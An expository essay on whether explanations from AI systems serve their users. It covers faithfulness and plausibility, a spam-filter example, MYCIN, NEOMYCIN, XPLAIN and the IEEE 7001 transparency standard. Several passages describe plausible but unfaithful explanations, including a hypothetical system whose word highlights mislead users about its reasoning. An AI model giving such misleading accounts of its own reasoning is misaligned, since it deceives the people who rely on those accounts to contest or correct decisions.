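# Functional integrity of explanations provided to users of AI systems

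## What an explanation must do for the person who relies on it

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why or how the system produced a particular output. People receive explanations when a bank's software rejects their loan application, or when an app recommends a particular video. The field of explainable AI (XAI) develops ways of producing them. Much of its work concerns neural networks, whose behaviour comes from very large sets of numbers that nobody can simply read as reasons. Part of the difficulty, however, is not technical. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) argues that what makes an explanation good depends on who wants it, what for and in what circumstances, so the field has no general definition of a good explanation.

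Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, imagine a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the software interpreted its inputs, so that they can improve it. The passenger wants to know that the car hit the wall to avoid killing someone. A court needs to know the rules behind the decision to work out who is responsible for the damage. All three explanations can be true, but none can replace another. A log of sensor readings doesn't help the passenger, and the explanation that satisfies the passenger doesn't establish who is liable.

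Gilpin and colleagues draw three factors from cases like this. The functional role of an explanation is what someone will use it for, such as debugging the system, challenging a decision or assigning blame. The audience matters because people know different things. A radiologist can use an account of the visual features in an X-ray, while another physician needs to know what those features mean. The third factor is the system's capabilities, meaning what it can access about its own reasoning. A decision tree contains the rule at each branch, but a neural network that recognises faces contains equations attached to individual nodes, and writing these up well does not turn them into rules about faces.

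### A spam filter with three words

A toy example makes it easier to pin down the terms. Suppose an email filter looks for three words and computes a score:

score = 4 × *prize* + 1 × *free* − 3 × *meeting*

A spam filter counts each word as 1 if it occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. A message that scores 4 or more goes to the spam folder. A school secretary writes to parents: "Free entry to the school fair, first prize a bicycle." The message scores 5, so the parents never see it. The secretary wants to know why, in order to write the next message so that it reaches them.

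The three weights and the threshold are the filter's internal representation, the values it stores and computes with. A neural network's internal representation consists of its weights, often billions of them, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes at each layer while processing an input.

Faithfulness is how far an explanation matches what actually produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation sounds to its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers kept confusing the two, and their paper is a standard reference for the distinction. With the spam filter, anyone can check faithfulness by doing the sum. With a large network, nobody can observe the reasoning directly, so researchers test for faithfulness through indirect signs, and the results can differ depending on which signs they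 use. A recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still calls this an open validation problem. Asking people to judge faithfulness does not solve it because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since an explanation is an approximation and will always differ from the model somewhere.

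A justification is a reason why a rule or decision is right, not an account of how the system reached it. "*Prize* adds 4 points" describes the process, while "Most messages that mention prizes are scams" would, if true, justify the 4 points. Martens and colleagues draw the same distinction in credit scoring, between why the system denied someone credit and why that person is not creditworthy. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) argues that practitioners mostly want the justification. A nurse or doctor who reads that kidney function added 0.15 to a dosage recommendation still does not know why the dose makes medical sense. The argument seems right, but there is a risk that a language model will write a sound medical rationale for a dose that the system arrived at in a quite different way.

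An explanation is more complete when it includes more of what produced the output. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) call this "the whole truth" and contrast it with soundness, "nothing but the truth". They gave 17 people explanations of a music recommender that varied in completeness and soundness, and the people with the fullest and most accurate explanations got three of the four best scores for understanding the recommender. With so few participants this is only a hint, but it went against the researchers' expectation that so much detail would overload people.

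The completeness of a representation is a property of the system instead: whether it holds, in a form that someone can retrieve, the facts that an answer to the user's question would cite. If the secretary asks why *prize* counts against a message at all, the filter has nothing to offer except the number 4. Perhaps an engineer remembers the scams that led to it. No method of inspecting the filter will recover them. (Gilpin and colleagues give "model completeness" as another name for faithfulness, so the word needs watching in this literature.)

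A post-hoc explanation comes after the output, from a separate method or a further query to the system. One such method is to delete words from the secretary's message and see whether it still goes to spam. It does without *free*, but it gets through without *prize*. SHAP, a widely used post-hoc method, is more systematic. It divides a result among the inputs according to how much each one adds, averaged over every order in which they could be added. With an empty message as the starting point, SHAP assigns 4 points of the filter's score to *prize* and 1 to *free*. When it is applied to the verdict instead, with spam as 1 and not spam as 0, it assigns 1 to *prize* and 0 to *free*. Both answers are correct, but only the second is much use to the secretary.

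Now consider some explanations that the email provider might send.

The explanation "The weighted sum of the words in your message exceeded the threshold" is perfectly faithful but useless. It holds for every message in the spam folder, so the secretary learns nothing about this one.

Suppose the school receives this explanation: "We did not recognise your address. Ask the parents to add you to their contacts." It is false, because the filter never reads addresses, yet it looks like the most helpful reply of all. The parents will add the school to their contacts, and the next message about a prize will disappear too. Martens and colleagues describe a lending example in which an explanation cites the applicant's employment stability, although the model does not use it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more serious case, in which a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend,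 along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the program's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case.

The reply "Your message contained *free*, a word that counts towards spam" is true, but when the secretary deletes the word, the score drops only from 5 to 4 and the message still goes to spam. The reply left out *prize*, the word that decided the verdict. With these weights, *free* never changes the verdict on any message. Such an omission can be deliberate. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a lender tells an applicant that a higher income, a longer time in the job and a smaller loan would together have brought approval. The lender does not tell her that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man.

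The secretary needs an explanation such as "Without the word *prize*, your message would have reached the inbox." This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. It is far from complete, since it omits the weights, the threshold and the word *free*, but the secretary doesn't need those to reword the message.

### Functional integrity

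"Functional integrity" has no settled definition in the literature. As a working definition, an explanation has it when it serves the user's purpose and is accurate about the parts of the system that matter for that purpose. The provider's remark about the weighted sum doesn't serve the user's purpose, and the story about the address is wrong about something that matters for it. The remark about *free* is true, but it omits something the user needs to know to reword the message.

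The working definition is probably closest to the list in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), which requires an explanation to be understandable, usable, and sufficiently accurate and truthful, and to satisfy the user's wish to know. The definition keeps the idea that an explanation can be true enough for a purpose, but doesn't require it to satisfy that wish.

An explanation could also be judged without regard to its truth, only by whether people do better with it than without it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, come close to this. They treat an explanation as information and value it by how much it improves people's decisions, measured against the best that anyone could do with the same facts. This test is useful because explanations often fail it. They cite an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions in which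 providing explanations brought no significant improvement in decision quality. They also prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the inputs and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. Such explanations can help people only because no one can extract everything from the raw facts.

Still, better decisions do not show that an explanation is true. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It actually highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights, so they accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. They perform better, but their beliefs about what the system relied on are false. The highlights would not help anyone work out which words to change to get a different answer. A measured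 benefit is therefore evidence only for the purpose tested, and the truth of the explanation must be checked separately.

In their table of ideal explanations, Gilpin and colleagues assign high faithfulness to developers and regulators, medium to users, and low to the people a decision affects, because explanations for that last group serve to build confidence. A patient can safely hear nothing about network weights, but low faithfulness is not harmless if the false or missing part is the one the patient acts on. Gilpin and colleagues themselves warn about systems that become trusted without being trustworthy, and a low standard for the people with the most at stake seems like a way to produce such systems.

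Nobody can apply the working definition until they have settled what the explanation is for, and the same person may want several things from one explanation.

### The photocopier experiment

The case against judging explanations by user satisfaction usually starts with an experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). The researchers studied 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at the City University of New York. An experimenter asked to go ahead of each person, giving no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which the researchers called "placebic", after the placebo. They counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

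| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For a large favour it worked no better than silence.

People often remember the first row but not the second. Gilpin and colleagues, for instance, cite the study as showing that people are satisfied with empty information in the form of an explanation. The experiment measured whether people stepped aside, not whether they were satisfied, and its estimates are imprecise. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, notes that each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people. In those groups, the 33-point gain from an empty reason has a standard error of 14 points. Across small and large favours combined, the gain is 12.5 points, with a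 standard error of 11. A partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), did not reproduce the result, though it used different wordings. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

Satisfaction remains an unreliable test even when people read an explanation carefully, as someone who has been refused a loan surely will, like the people asked for the large favour in the second row. The secretary would soon see that "the weighted sum exceeded the threshold" explains nothing, but no amount of attention would reveal that the story about the address was false, because nothing in it looks wrong.

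Later experiments with software suggest the same thing as the first row. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people a mock nutrition app. One group read lines such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and their trust ratings were close to those of the group that got real explanations. With ten people per group, this result is suggestive at most.

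In a larger test, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age at which to claim US Social Security benefits. After each practice case, a third of them read an empty explanation (filing at 70 pays this person the most), a third read an informative one (this person will live long, so a later and larger monthly payment is worth the wait), and a third read none. Everyone then faced ten new cases without help. The people who had read informative explanations missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, against 3.1 years for those who had read empty ones and 2.9 for those who had read none. Only the gap between informative and empty was statistically significant on this measure, although the informative group also earned more in accuracy bonuses than either of the others. Both groups that got explanations were equally satisfied with the AI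 agent that gave them, so their satisfaction with the agent did not show whether its explanations had taught them anything. Ratings of the practice session did track performance somewhat.

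## MYCIN, a medical program that could recite its rules but not justify them

The spam filter's weights fit on one line, but nobody could learn from them why *prize* counts against a message. MYCIN had the same limitation on a much larger scale. Researchers at Stanford built it in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating blood infections and meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. It was an expert system, a program that stores specialists' knowledge as if/then rules, and it had about 400 of them. Doctors could question MYCIN while using it, and its answers came directly from the rules it was applying.

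### From a goal to a question

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, a method programmers call backward chaining. To identify the organism behind an infection, for example, it went one by one through the rules whose conclusions named an organism. If it had not yet established whether a rule's condition held, establishing that became a new goal with its own rules, and the process repeated. When no rule could supply a fact, the program asked the doctor. MYCIN stored every goal, rule and question in a tree as it went.

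*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the program turned its rules into English. Rule writers built the rules from about 60 basic functions, each with a fill-in-the-blank template. Rule 009 is a few lines of code that use three of these functions. Its English version states roughly that if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The .8 is a certainty factor, on a scale where 1 means definite. Nobody had to write a separate explanation for each rule, and the English could not become outdated when someone changed a rule.

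When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then printed the rule that needed the answer, starting with the conditions already settled, and the goal that the rule served. Typing WHY again moved one step further up the reasoning tree, while HOW moved down it to the rules that had established a fact. If the doctor had supplied the fact, the program printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

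Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces a consultation about a patient, J. Smith. Question 23 is whether Smith is a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN responds that the answer will help determine whether Smith is immunosuppressed, and prints Rule 343: a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. The doctor types WHY again and gets Rule 395, under which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids. A third WHY brings up Rule 543. MYCIN has already established that the infection is bacterial meningitis and that there is only circumstantial evidence about the organism. Under the rule, if Smith is also receiving corticosteroids, there is evidence for *E. coli* (.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

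The doctor now answers NO. Working back along the same chain, the program concludes that Smith is not a compromised host, so not immunosuppressed, and so not on steroids, which means Rule 543 fails. This one answer makes two further questions unnecessary. When the doctor later asks whether the program considered steroids, the program shows which condition of Rule 543 failed and cites Rule 395 as the reason.

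These answers are hard to fault for faithfulness, because MYCIN printed the rules it was running, but they were less complete. Wallis and Shortliffe (1982), in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, point out that each answer described only part of the reasoning, and that a user who wanted the overall scheme had to ask for every rule. Users could add a number to WHY to get a summary of several rules at once, but they seldom did.

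The dialogue has functional integrity for a doctor who wants to know what a question is for or which earlier answer caused the program's mistake, but not for one who wants to know why steroids should suggest *E. coli*. A fourth WHY would only have led to a more general goal. Randall Davis, who built the explanation facility, noted in 1976 that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer a WHY in any other sense.

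The certainty factors in such rules were opaque too. Clancey reports that they generally mixed probability with a judgement of how important it was to consider the organism when choosing a treatment. The rule held only the resulting number, so nobody could recover the two parts from it. A reader would naturally take the .4 beside *E. coli* for the strength of the evidence alone.

### The tetracycline rule

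One of MYCIN's simplest rules reads, "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." (Clancey's later accounts put the age at seven.) Tetracycline, an antibiotic, settles in a young child's growing bones through chelation and turns the permanent teeth black. Doctors avoid the drug because people do not want black teeth. MYCIN contained the age and the prohibition, but none of the medical or social reasons behind them.

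Clancey joined the project in January 1975 and that April wrote an essay on why this rule was so difficult to understand. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), he recalls that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. No explainer attached to MYCIN could have told him, because even one with fluent English and access to every line of the program would have found only the same age and the same prohibition. MYCIN's representation was incomplete, whereas in a neural network the causes of an output are all present but hard to read.

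Whether this matters depends on what the doctor needs. The rule is enough for a doctor who only wonders why tetracycline is missing from a list of recommended drugs. But suppose tetracycline is the only drug available for a six-year-old with an infection that might be fatal. A doctor who knows that tetracycline stains children's teeth but will not kill the child can break the rule, knowing what harm to expect. The rule alone does not indicate how serious that harm is.

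Clancey's second case is meningitis caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus found in California's San Joaquin Valley. The disease once appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area after freak winds carried the fungus there, infecting people who had not travelled to the valley. A rule based on where the patient has been fails in such cases, but a person who knows that travel mattered only as a means of exposure to the fungus can work out what happened.

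MYCIN performed well without the justifications for its rules, so nobody had to include them. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) compares such programs to a cook who can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often could not. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they consciously went through. He argues that they don't need the steps, because chelation works the same way from one child to the next and doesn't have to be thought through again. He does not say how many physicians he asked or how many failed, so this is an observation from working with them, not a measurement. If he is right, MYCIN's programmers could not always have filled the gap by interviewing the experts more carefully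 about how they reasoned, and somebody would have had to consult the pharmacology.

The reasons people give for a rule may also be false. Medical students have long learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helps them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research has discredited this account, but Clancey still considers it a useful mnemonic. However, it could mislead a student who wants to work out when the rule will fail.

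An explanation that gives true reasons also has no obvious stopping point. The explanation of the tetracycline rule could continue into the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey observes that most people are content to stop at the drug's effect on teeth, because that connects the rule to something they already understand.

Wallis and Shortliffe tried to let a program choose how detailed its explanations should be. They gave each concept in a causal chain a complexity score and each user an expertise score from 1 to 10. One of their chains leads from an overactive parathyroid gland to kidney stones in seven steps. A user at level 3 sees the two ends of the chain and any concepts with complexity scores between 3 and 5, so the explanation is that the overactive gland raises blood calcium, which causes the stones. If the user asks for more detail, the upper limit rises to 7, which adds the breakdown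 of bone and the calcium in the urine. The method can only omit or restore steps that someone has already entered.

### Why this question before that one?

Clancey ran into these problems because he was trying to teach. By early 1979 he had built GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules to discuss cases with medical students. Because the rules came from experts, he expected students to be able to learn from them.

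Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, describes the exchange that changed his mind. A student suggests that *Neisseria* may be causing a patient's infection because the patient is 34. GUIDON replies that the age is not evidence for this, yet one of MYCIN's rules links ages between 15 and 55 to *Neisseria*. The program has not yet settled that rule's other conditions, so MYCIN has drawn no conclusion and GUIDON rejects the student's suggestion.

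GUIDON could not have given a better reply using the rules as written. In the rule about *Neisseria*, age is the evidence. Under another rule, if a patient with bacterial meningitis is over 17 and an alcoholic, the cause may be *Diplococcus*. There, age only keeps the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. Both rules list age as one condition among several, without marking this difference. GUIDON's reply reflected the state of MYCIN's reasoning, but it was wrong about medicine, which the student was using GUIDON to learn.

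The order of MYCIN's questions raised a similar problem. Clancey asks why the program establishes that an infection is meningitis before it checks whether it is bacterial. It does so because the person who wrote the rule put the conditions in that order. That person wanted to move from general categories to specific ones, but did not record this reason.

MYCIN considered alcoholism before steroids because it tried rules in the order in which people had entered them, and the alcoholism rule is number 535 while the steroids rule is 543. There was no medical reason to record. In one consultation it asked about alcoholism, then about a hospital-acquired infection and inflammation of the throat and ear, and then about removal of the spleen, which bore on the same organism as the alcoholism. A doctor might well look for a line of thought in this sequence, but any explanation that supplied one would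 have been made up.

Clancey sorted what was missing into three kinds of knowledge. The steroids rule shows what each contributes.

| Knowledge | What it covers | For the steroids rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | The plan that puts goals and hypotheses in order | Look for factors that widen the range of possible causes |
| Structural | The categories through which the plan finds the relevant rules | Taking steroids is one way of being a compromised host, and compromised hosts get meningitis from unusual organisms |
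| Support | The reason why the rule is right | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |

Some of MYCIN's structure and strategy was implicit in the order of its rules' conditions, so the program could follow it but not report it. MYCIN contained no support, meaning the knowledge that justifies the rules, so that gap needed a different repair.

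### NEOMYCIN: writing the strategy down

NEOMYCIN was a rebuilt version of MYCIN with an explicit strategy. Clancey and Letsinger (1981) show in *NEOMYCIN* how they broke rules into parts, using the rule about alcoholics as an example.

1. The order of the conditions made MYCIN ask first whether there was an infection, then whether it was meningitis, then whether it was bacterial. In NEOMYCIN these categories form an explicit family tree of diseases. (MYCIN had no such tree. Nowhere did it state that *Diplococcus* is a bacterium.)
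2. The condition about age became a separate screening rule.
3. MYCIN gave circumstantial evidence such as alcoholism less weight when laboratory evidence was available. It repeated this principle in 40 pairs of rules. NEOMYCIN keeps the weighing of evidence apart from the medical associations.
4. What remained was the medical core of the rule, the link between alcoholism and *Diplococcus*.

A set of meta-rules, which contained no medical terms, then determined what the program did next. Under one of them, if two diseases being considered differed in some feature of the disease process, the program would ask a question to tell them apart.

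Clancey and Letsinger show this rule applied to Mike, a four-year-old with double vision, a headache and a stiff neck. NEOMYCIN's possible diagnoses include a brain abscess and chronic meningitis. Both are chronic infections of the central nervous system, but an abscess is confined to one place. The program therefore asks whether Mike has focal neurological signs, which would point to trouble in one part of the brain.

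The program can explain the purpose of that question if the doctor asks. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, distinguish concrete explanations, which refer to the case at hand, from abstract ones, which state the general principle. Here, a concrete explanation would mention the abscess and the meningitis, while an abstract one would be that the program is trying to discriminate between two hypotheses, a principle a student can apply to other diseases. To keep answers short, the explainer mentions a step only when it changes the program's focus, and leaves out routine rule applications.

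The strategy came partly from tape recordings of Tim Beckett, a Stanford physician known as a good teacher. He told students to ask a few general questions before focusing on specifics, and not to leave out the important possibilities at the top. Clancey does not claim that doctors consciously run through such principles each time. But NEOMYCIN did, so an explanation that cited them accurately described the program's reasoning, even if it was only a hypothesis about doctors.

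That faithfulness depended on changing how the program reasoned. Beckett's advice could not have explained MYCIN's reasoning, because MYCIN did not follow it. In preliminary runs, the new program gave results comparable to MYCIN's while asking fewer questions. The work was slow, and Clancey and his colleagues spent many hours with the people who originally wrote the rules to find out what the conditions were for.

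The research concentrated on strategy and structure. Clancey wanted to avoid what he called "the bottomless pit of support explanations". A question like the one about tetracycline needed another approach.

### XPLAIN: keeping the record of how the program came about

William Swartout, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. The drug's effective dose is not far below its toxic dose. The Advisor reduced the dose for patients with conditions that made the drug more dangerous.

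In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) sorts their questions into three types. Some were about method, such as how the program calculated a target. Some asked for a justification, such as "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" Others were about what the program's own questions meant. For example, one user did not know whether to call a patient's kidney function stable when it was abnormal but steady.

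The old Advisor could handle only the first type. If it asked for the level of calcium in the blood and the user typed "why?", it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium. This was accurate, but it didn't explain what calcium has to do with digitalis, which is what a doctor would want to know.

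The programmer had used the answer to write the code but had not included it in the code. Swartout's solution was to have a computer write the program and record its reasoning. XPLAIN did this in five steps.

1. Swartout entered a domain model, a set of facts about causes and effects. Low potassium, high calcium and digitalis each raise the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Raised automaticity can bring on ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous rhythm.
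2. He also entered domain principles, which are general methods. One of them says, in effect: find anything that causes a dangerous change that the drug also causes, and if the patient has it, give less of the drug.
3. An automatic programmer began with the goal "administer digitalis" and divided it into smaller goals. When it reached the goal of anticipating toxicity, it searched the model for findings that fitted the principle. High calcium and low potassium both did, and so it produced two instructions, one to reduce the dose for each.
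4. It then had to decide what should happen to a patient with both. The model showed that neither finding causes the other and that their effects add up, so the programmer placed the two reductions one after the other. It also required each reduction to multiply the dose by a number below 1, because repeated subtraction might have produced a negative dose.
5. It continued until only basic operations were left, and it stored the whole tree of goals together with the facts and principles behind each branch.

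The explainer reads this record. When XPLAIN's version of the Advisor asks for the potassium level and the user types "why?", the explainer finds the current step in the tree, skips any bookkeeping that would confuse a doctor, and names the goal above it. Then it states the facts that fitted the principle. It explains that the system is anticipating toxicity, that low potassium raises automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, that digitalis also raises automaticity, and that the program therefore lowers the dose if potassium is low. If the user types "why?" at the next question, about calcium, the explainer gives a shorter answer that points to the parallel with potassium.

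Someone could have produced much the same explanations by attaching a note to each step of the old program. Swartout calls this canned text and objects that a programmer can change either the code or the note and forget to update the other. XPLAIN derives the code and the explanation from the same facts, so both change when someone corrects the domain model and reruns the automatic programmer. The justification is therefore also a true account of where the code came from, which a hand-written note about tetracycline and teeth would not be, even if the medicine were correct.

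This discipline exposed an error in how the old Advisor handled myxedema, a thyroid disease. The Advisor counted myxedema among the conditions that make a patient more sensitive to digitalis, and multiplied the dose by 0.67. When Swartout tried to fit the disease into the domain model, its effect did not add to the others as the principle required. According to the medical literature, myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body, and the program should have accounted for the disease when calculating excretion. The Advisor had accurately reported its adjustment to the dose, which shows that an explanation can match the program and still pass on its mistake.

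XPLAIN also had gaps. In one example, a patient's calcium is 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. The record includes a reason for reducing the dose but none for choosing 0.8, because the system asked its developer for such constants. XPLAIN also could not explain the check that the effects are additive, although Swartout concedes that this is partly a medical matter. He had rebuilt only major portions of the Advisor.

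### Clancey's second thoughts

In 1983 Clancey treated support knowledge as an objective record of why a rule is correct, but by 1993 he no longer did. In his notes from that year he calls the justification of a rule a "design rationale", and writes that people can produce any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances change. He thought a good rationale describes what was wrong with the previous version in use, so that people can build a better version. He had once titled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but later decided it would have been more accurate to call them the team's representations of what three particular doctors knew.

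The revision fits Clancey's earlier observation about physicians. If they follow a rule without thinking of its reasons, any explanation they give when asked is likely to be reconstructed afterward and to be poor evidence of how the rule came about. Clancey was still looking for the reason behind the tetracycline rule after it was in the program.

Some justifications are still better than others. Tetracycline does discolour children's teeth, and a doctor who is thinking of breaking the rule needs to know that, whether or not the rule's author had it in mind. But the revision undermines the hope of completing a program like MYCIN by adding the one correct reason to each rule. Doctors in another situation might need a different reason, such as which other drugs were available when the experts wrote the rule.

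### Evidence from users

*Explanation as a Topic*, a retrospective chapter from the MYCIN project, mentions a survey of 200 physicians that found good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. Users in Swartout's 1979 trials also asked for justifications without prompting, although he did not formally analyze the recordings. Neither result shows that explanations improved anyone's decisions.

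Clancey offers one student as evidence for NEOMYCIN's approach: Beckett's best pupil, who obviously followed the procedure that Beckett taught. Clancey calls this an "existence proof" but grants that other students might not find the approach useful. The example is evidence about a good human teacher, and the best student in a class may not be the one who most needs the teaching.

Swartout describes XPLAIN's explanations as superior to the old ones, and most people comparing the two would probably agree. But his paper reports no trial of them with users, and neither does Clancey and Letsinger's. One direct test would have been to give doctors a case in which they should break the tetracycline rule, tell half of them that the rule is meant to protect children's teeth, and count how many in each group prescribed the drug.

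## IEEE 7001, a standard that assesses whether an explanation is offered

Clancey and Swartout judged their own programs' explanations, but a hospital or a regulator has to assess systems that somebody else built. For a long time, it had little guidance except principles. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, cite a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI called for transparency, more than for any other principle. The guidelines they discuss define transparency vaguely, and no two definitions agree. The researchers helped draft a standard that would turn the principle into requirements an assessor can check.

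The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body, approved the standard as IEEE 7001-2021 in December 2021, published it in March 2022 and lists it as active (IEEE, 2022). The P in the paper's title refers to the draft version.

### The definition and the levels

In the draft, transparency means that an autonomous system, or the people who designed it, give information to someone with a stake in what it does. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented in a form and at a level of abstraction meaningful to the recipient. Winfield and colleagues explain that "honest" rules out anything false or deceptive. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the later wording, which uses "truthful" instead. This is a small improvement, because a manufacturer can pass on a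 false explanation in good faith.

In the standard, "autonomous system" means anything that makes decisions in response to input, with varying degrees of human involvement. The standard therefore applies to chatbots and loan software as well as drones and care robots.

Like functional integrity, the definition requires the explanation to be true and depends on who receives it. But it leaves out what that person wants to do with the information, and it covers only the causes of behaviour. MYCIN's printed rules would satisfy it, yet a doctor could not learn from them why young children should not have tetracycline.

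The standard distinguishes five groups of people:

- End users need a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why.
- The general public and bystanders need to recognise an autonomous system as one, and to know what data it collects about them.
- Safety certifiers need evidence of how the designers checked the system.
- Accident investigators need a record of what happened and, ideally, of how the system made its decisions beforehand.
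- Lawyers and expert witnesses need to interpret the investigators' findings, and may also want to know how well the manufacturer manages quality and ethical risk.

Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. The paper gives a shortened version of the users' scale, worded to apply to robots. Schor and colleagues worked from a later draft, dated August 2021, and found no significant differences between its user levels and those in the published standard.

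| Level for end users | Earlier draft, for robots | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Little or no transparency |
| 1 | A user manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | Accessible information, including scenarios and general principles of operation |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the robot's previous action in displayed or spoken text | A function that briefly explains the system's most recent activity on request |
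| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | A function that briefly explains the system's activity in a given situation |
| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation of the behaviour, adapted to the user's needs and context |

The working group chose to make the higher levels difficult. Level 1 describes what a well-designed product would normally include, while levels 3 and 4 went beyond the state of the art in robotics when the group wrote them. Since then, language models have made it easy for a robot to answer either question fluently, but making sure that the answer is true remains hard.

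Each level for accident investigators includes the ones below it. At level 1, a robot records its surroundings so that investigators can play the recording back. At level 2, it keeps a time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and movements. Level 3 adds the robot's high-level decisions, in a standard format, and level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions. At level 5, the designers also supply tools for visualising the log. The step to level 4 is important in practice. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes driverless cars whose recorders showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why.

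A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups, so a robot with a decent manual complies. Winfield and colleagues accept that the statement "system x is compliant" would therefore mislead people, and they want manufacturers to report the level for every group. The levels are independent, so a robot can score 3 for users and 0 for investigators. An ethical risk assessment should guide which levels a particular product needs.

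### A teddy bear and a vacuum cleaner

The standard supports two procedures. A System Transparency Assessment grades an existing system, and a System Transparency Specification sets the levels a planned system should reach. Winfield and colleagues illustrate both with invented products.

RoboTED is a robot teddy bear. It recognises faces through cameras in its eyes, holds conversations through a chatbot that runs in the cloud, and shuffles and crawls like a baby. An earlier ethical risk assessment found that a child might become addicted to the bear or believe that it cared for them, and that children and parents might trust it too much. It also found that the bear kept no log, which would make any accident almost impossible to investigate. The transparency assessment assumes that the manufacturer has since added a log.

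The second product is a cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes. Its maker, nextVac, already sells home vacuum cleaners. The company first visits healthcare facilities and talks to staff and cleaning contractors. It then writes the transparency specification, uses it to draft a product design, and does an ethical risk assessment of the design. It repeats these steps until the design is feasible and addresses both the risks and the transparency needs.

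| Group | RoboTED: level reached and evidence | nextVac: level required and what it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: a manual for parents, and an interactive online guide for parents and children | 1 and 2: a manual, and an interactive online guide for operators and facilities managers |
| Public | 1: the bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes | 1 and 2: lights and sounds indicate what the robot is doing, its sensors are easy to locate, and the public can read what data it stores |
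| Certifiers | 2: a toy safety certificate, and descriptions of the system and its validation | 3: safety certification, the same kinds of description, and a simulation of the robot |
| Investigators | 2: a data log | 3: a data log that includes high-level decisions |
| Lawyers | 2: an ethical risk assessment | 4: certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and audit trails for all of these |

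The nextVac specification also includes reasons for not requiring more. Users do not get a "why" function because the robot has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds will indicate. Investigators do not get logged reasons because the robot is simple and does not learn. Winfield and colleagues see recording these justifications as one of the benefits of the procedure, and they are probably right, because a company that has to justify leaving out an explanation may notice that someone needs it. For example, a nurse who finds the robot stopped across a doorway can see from its lights that it has stopped, but may want to know what would make it move.

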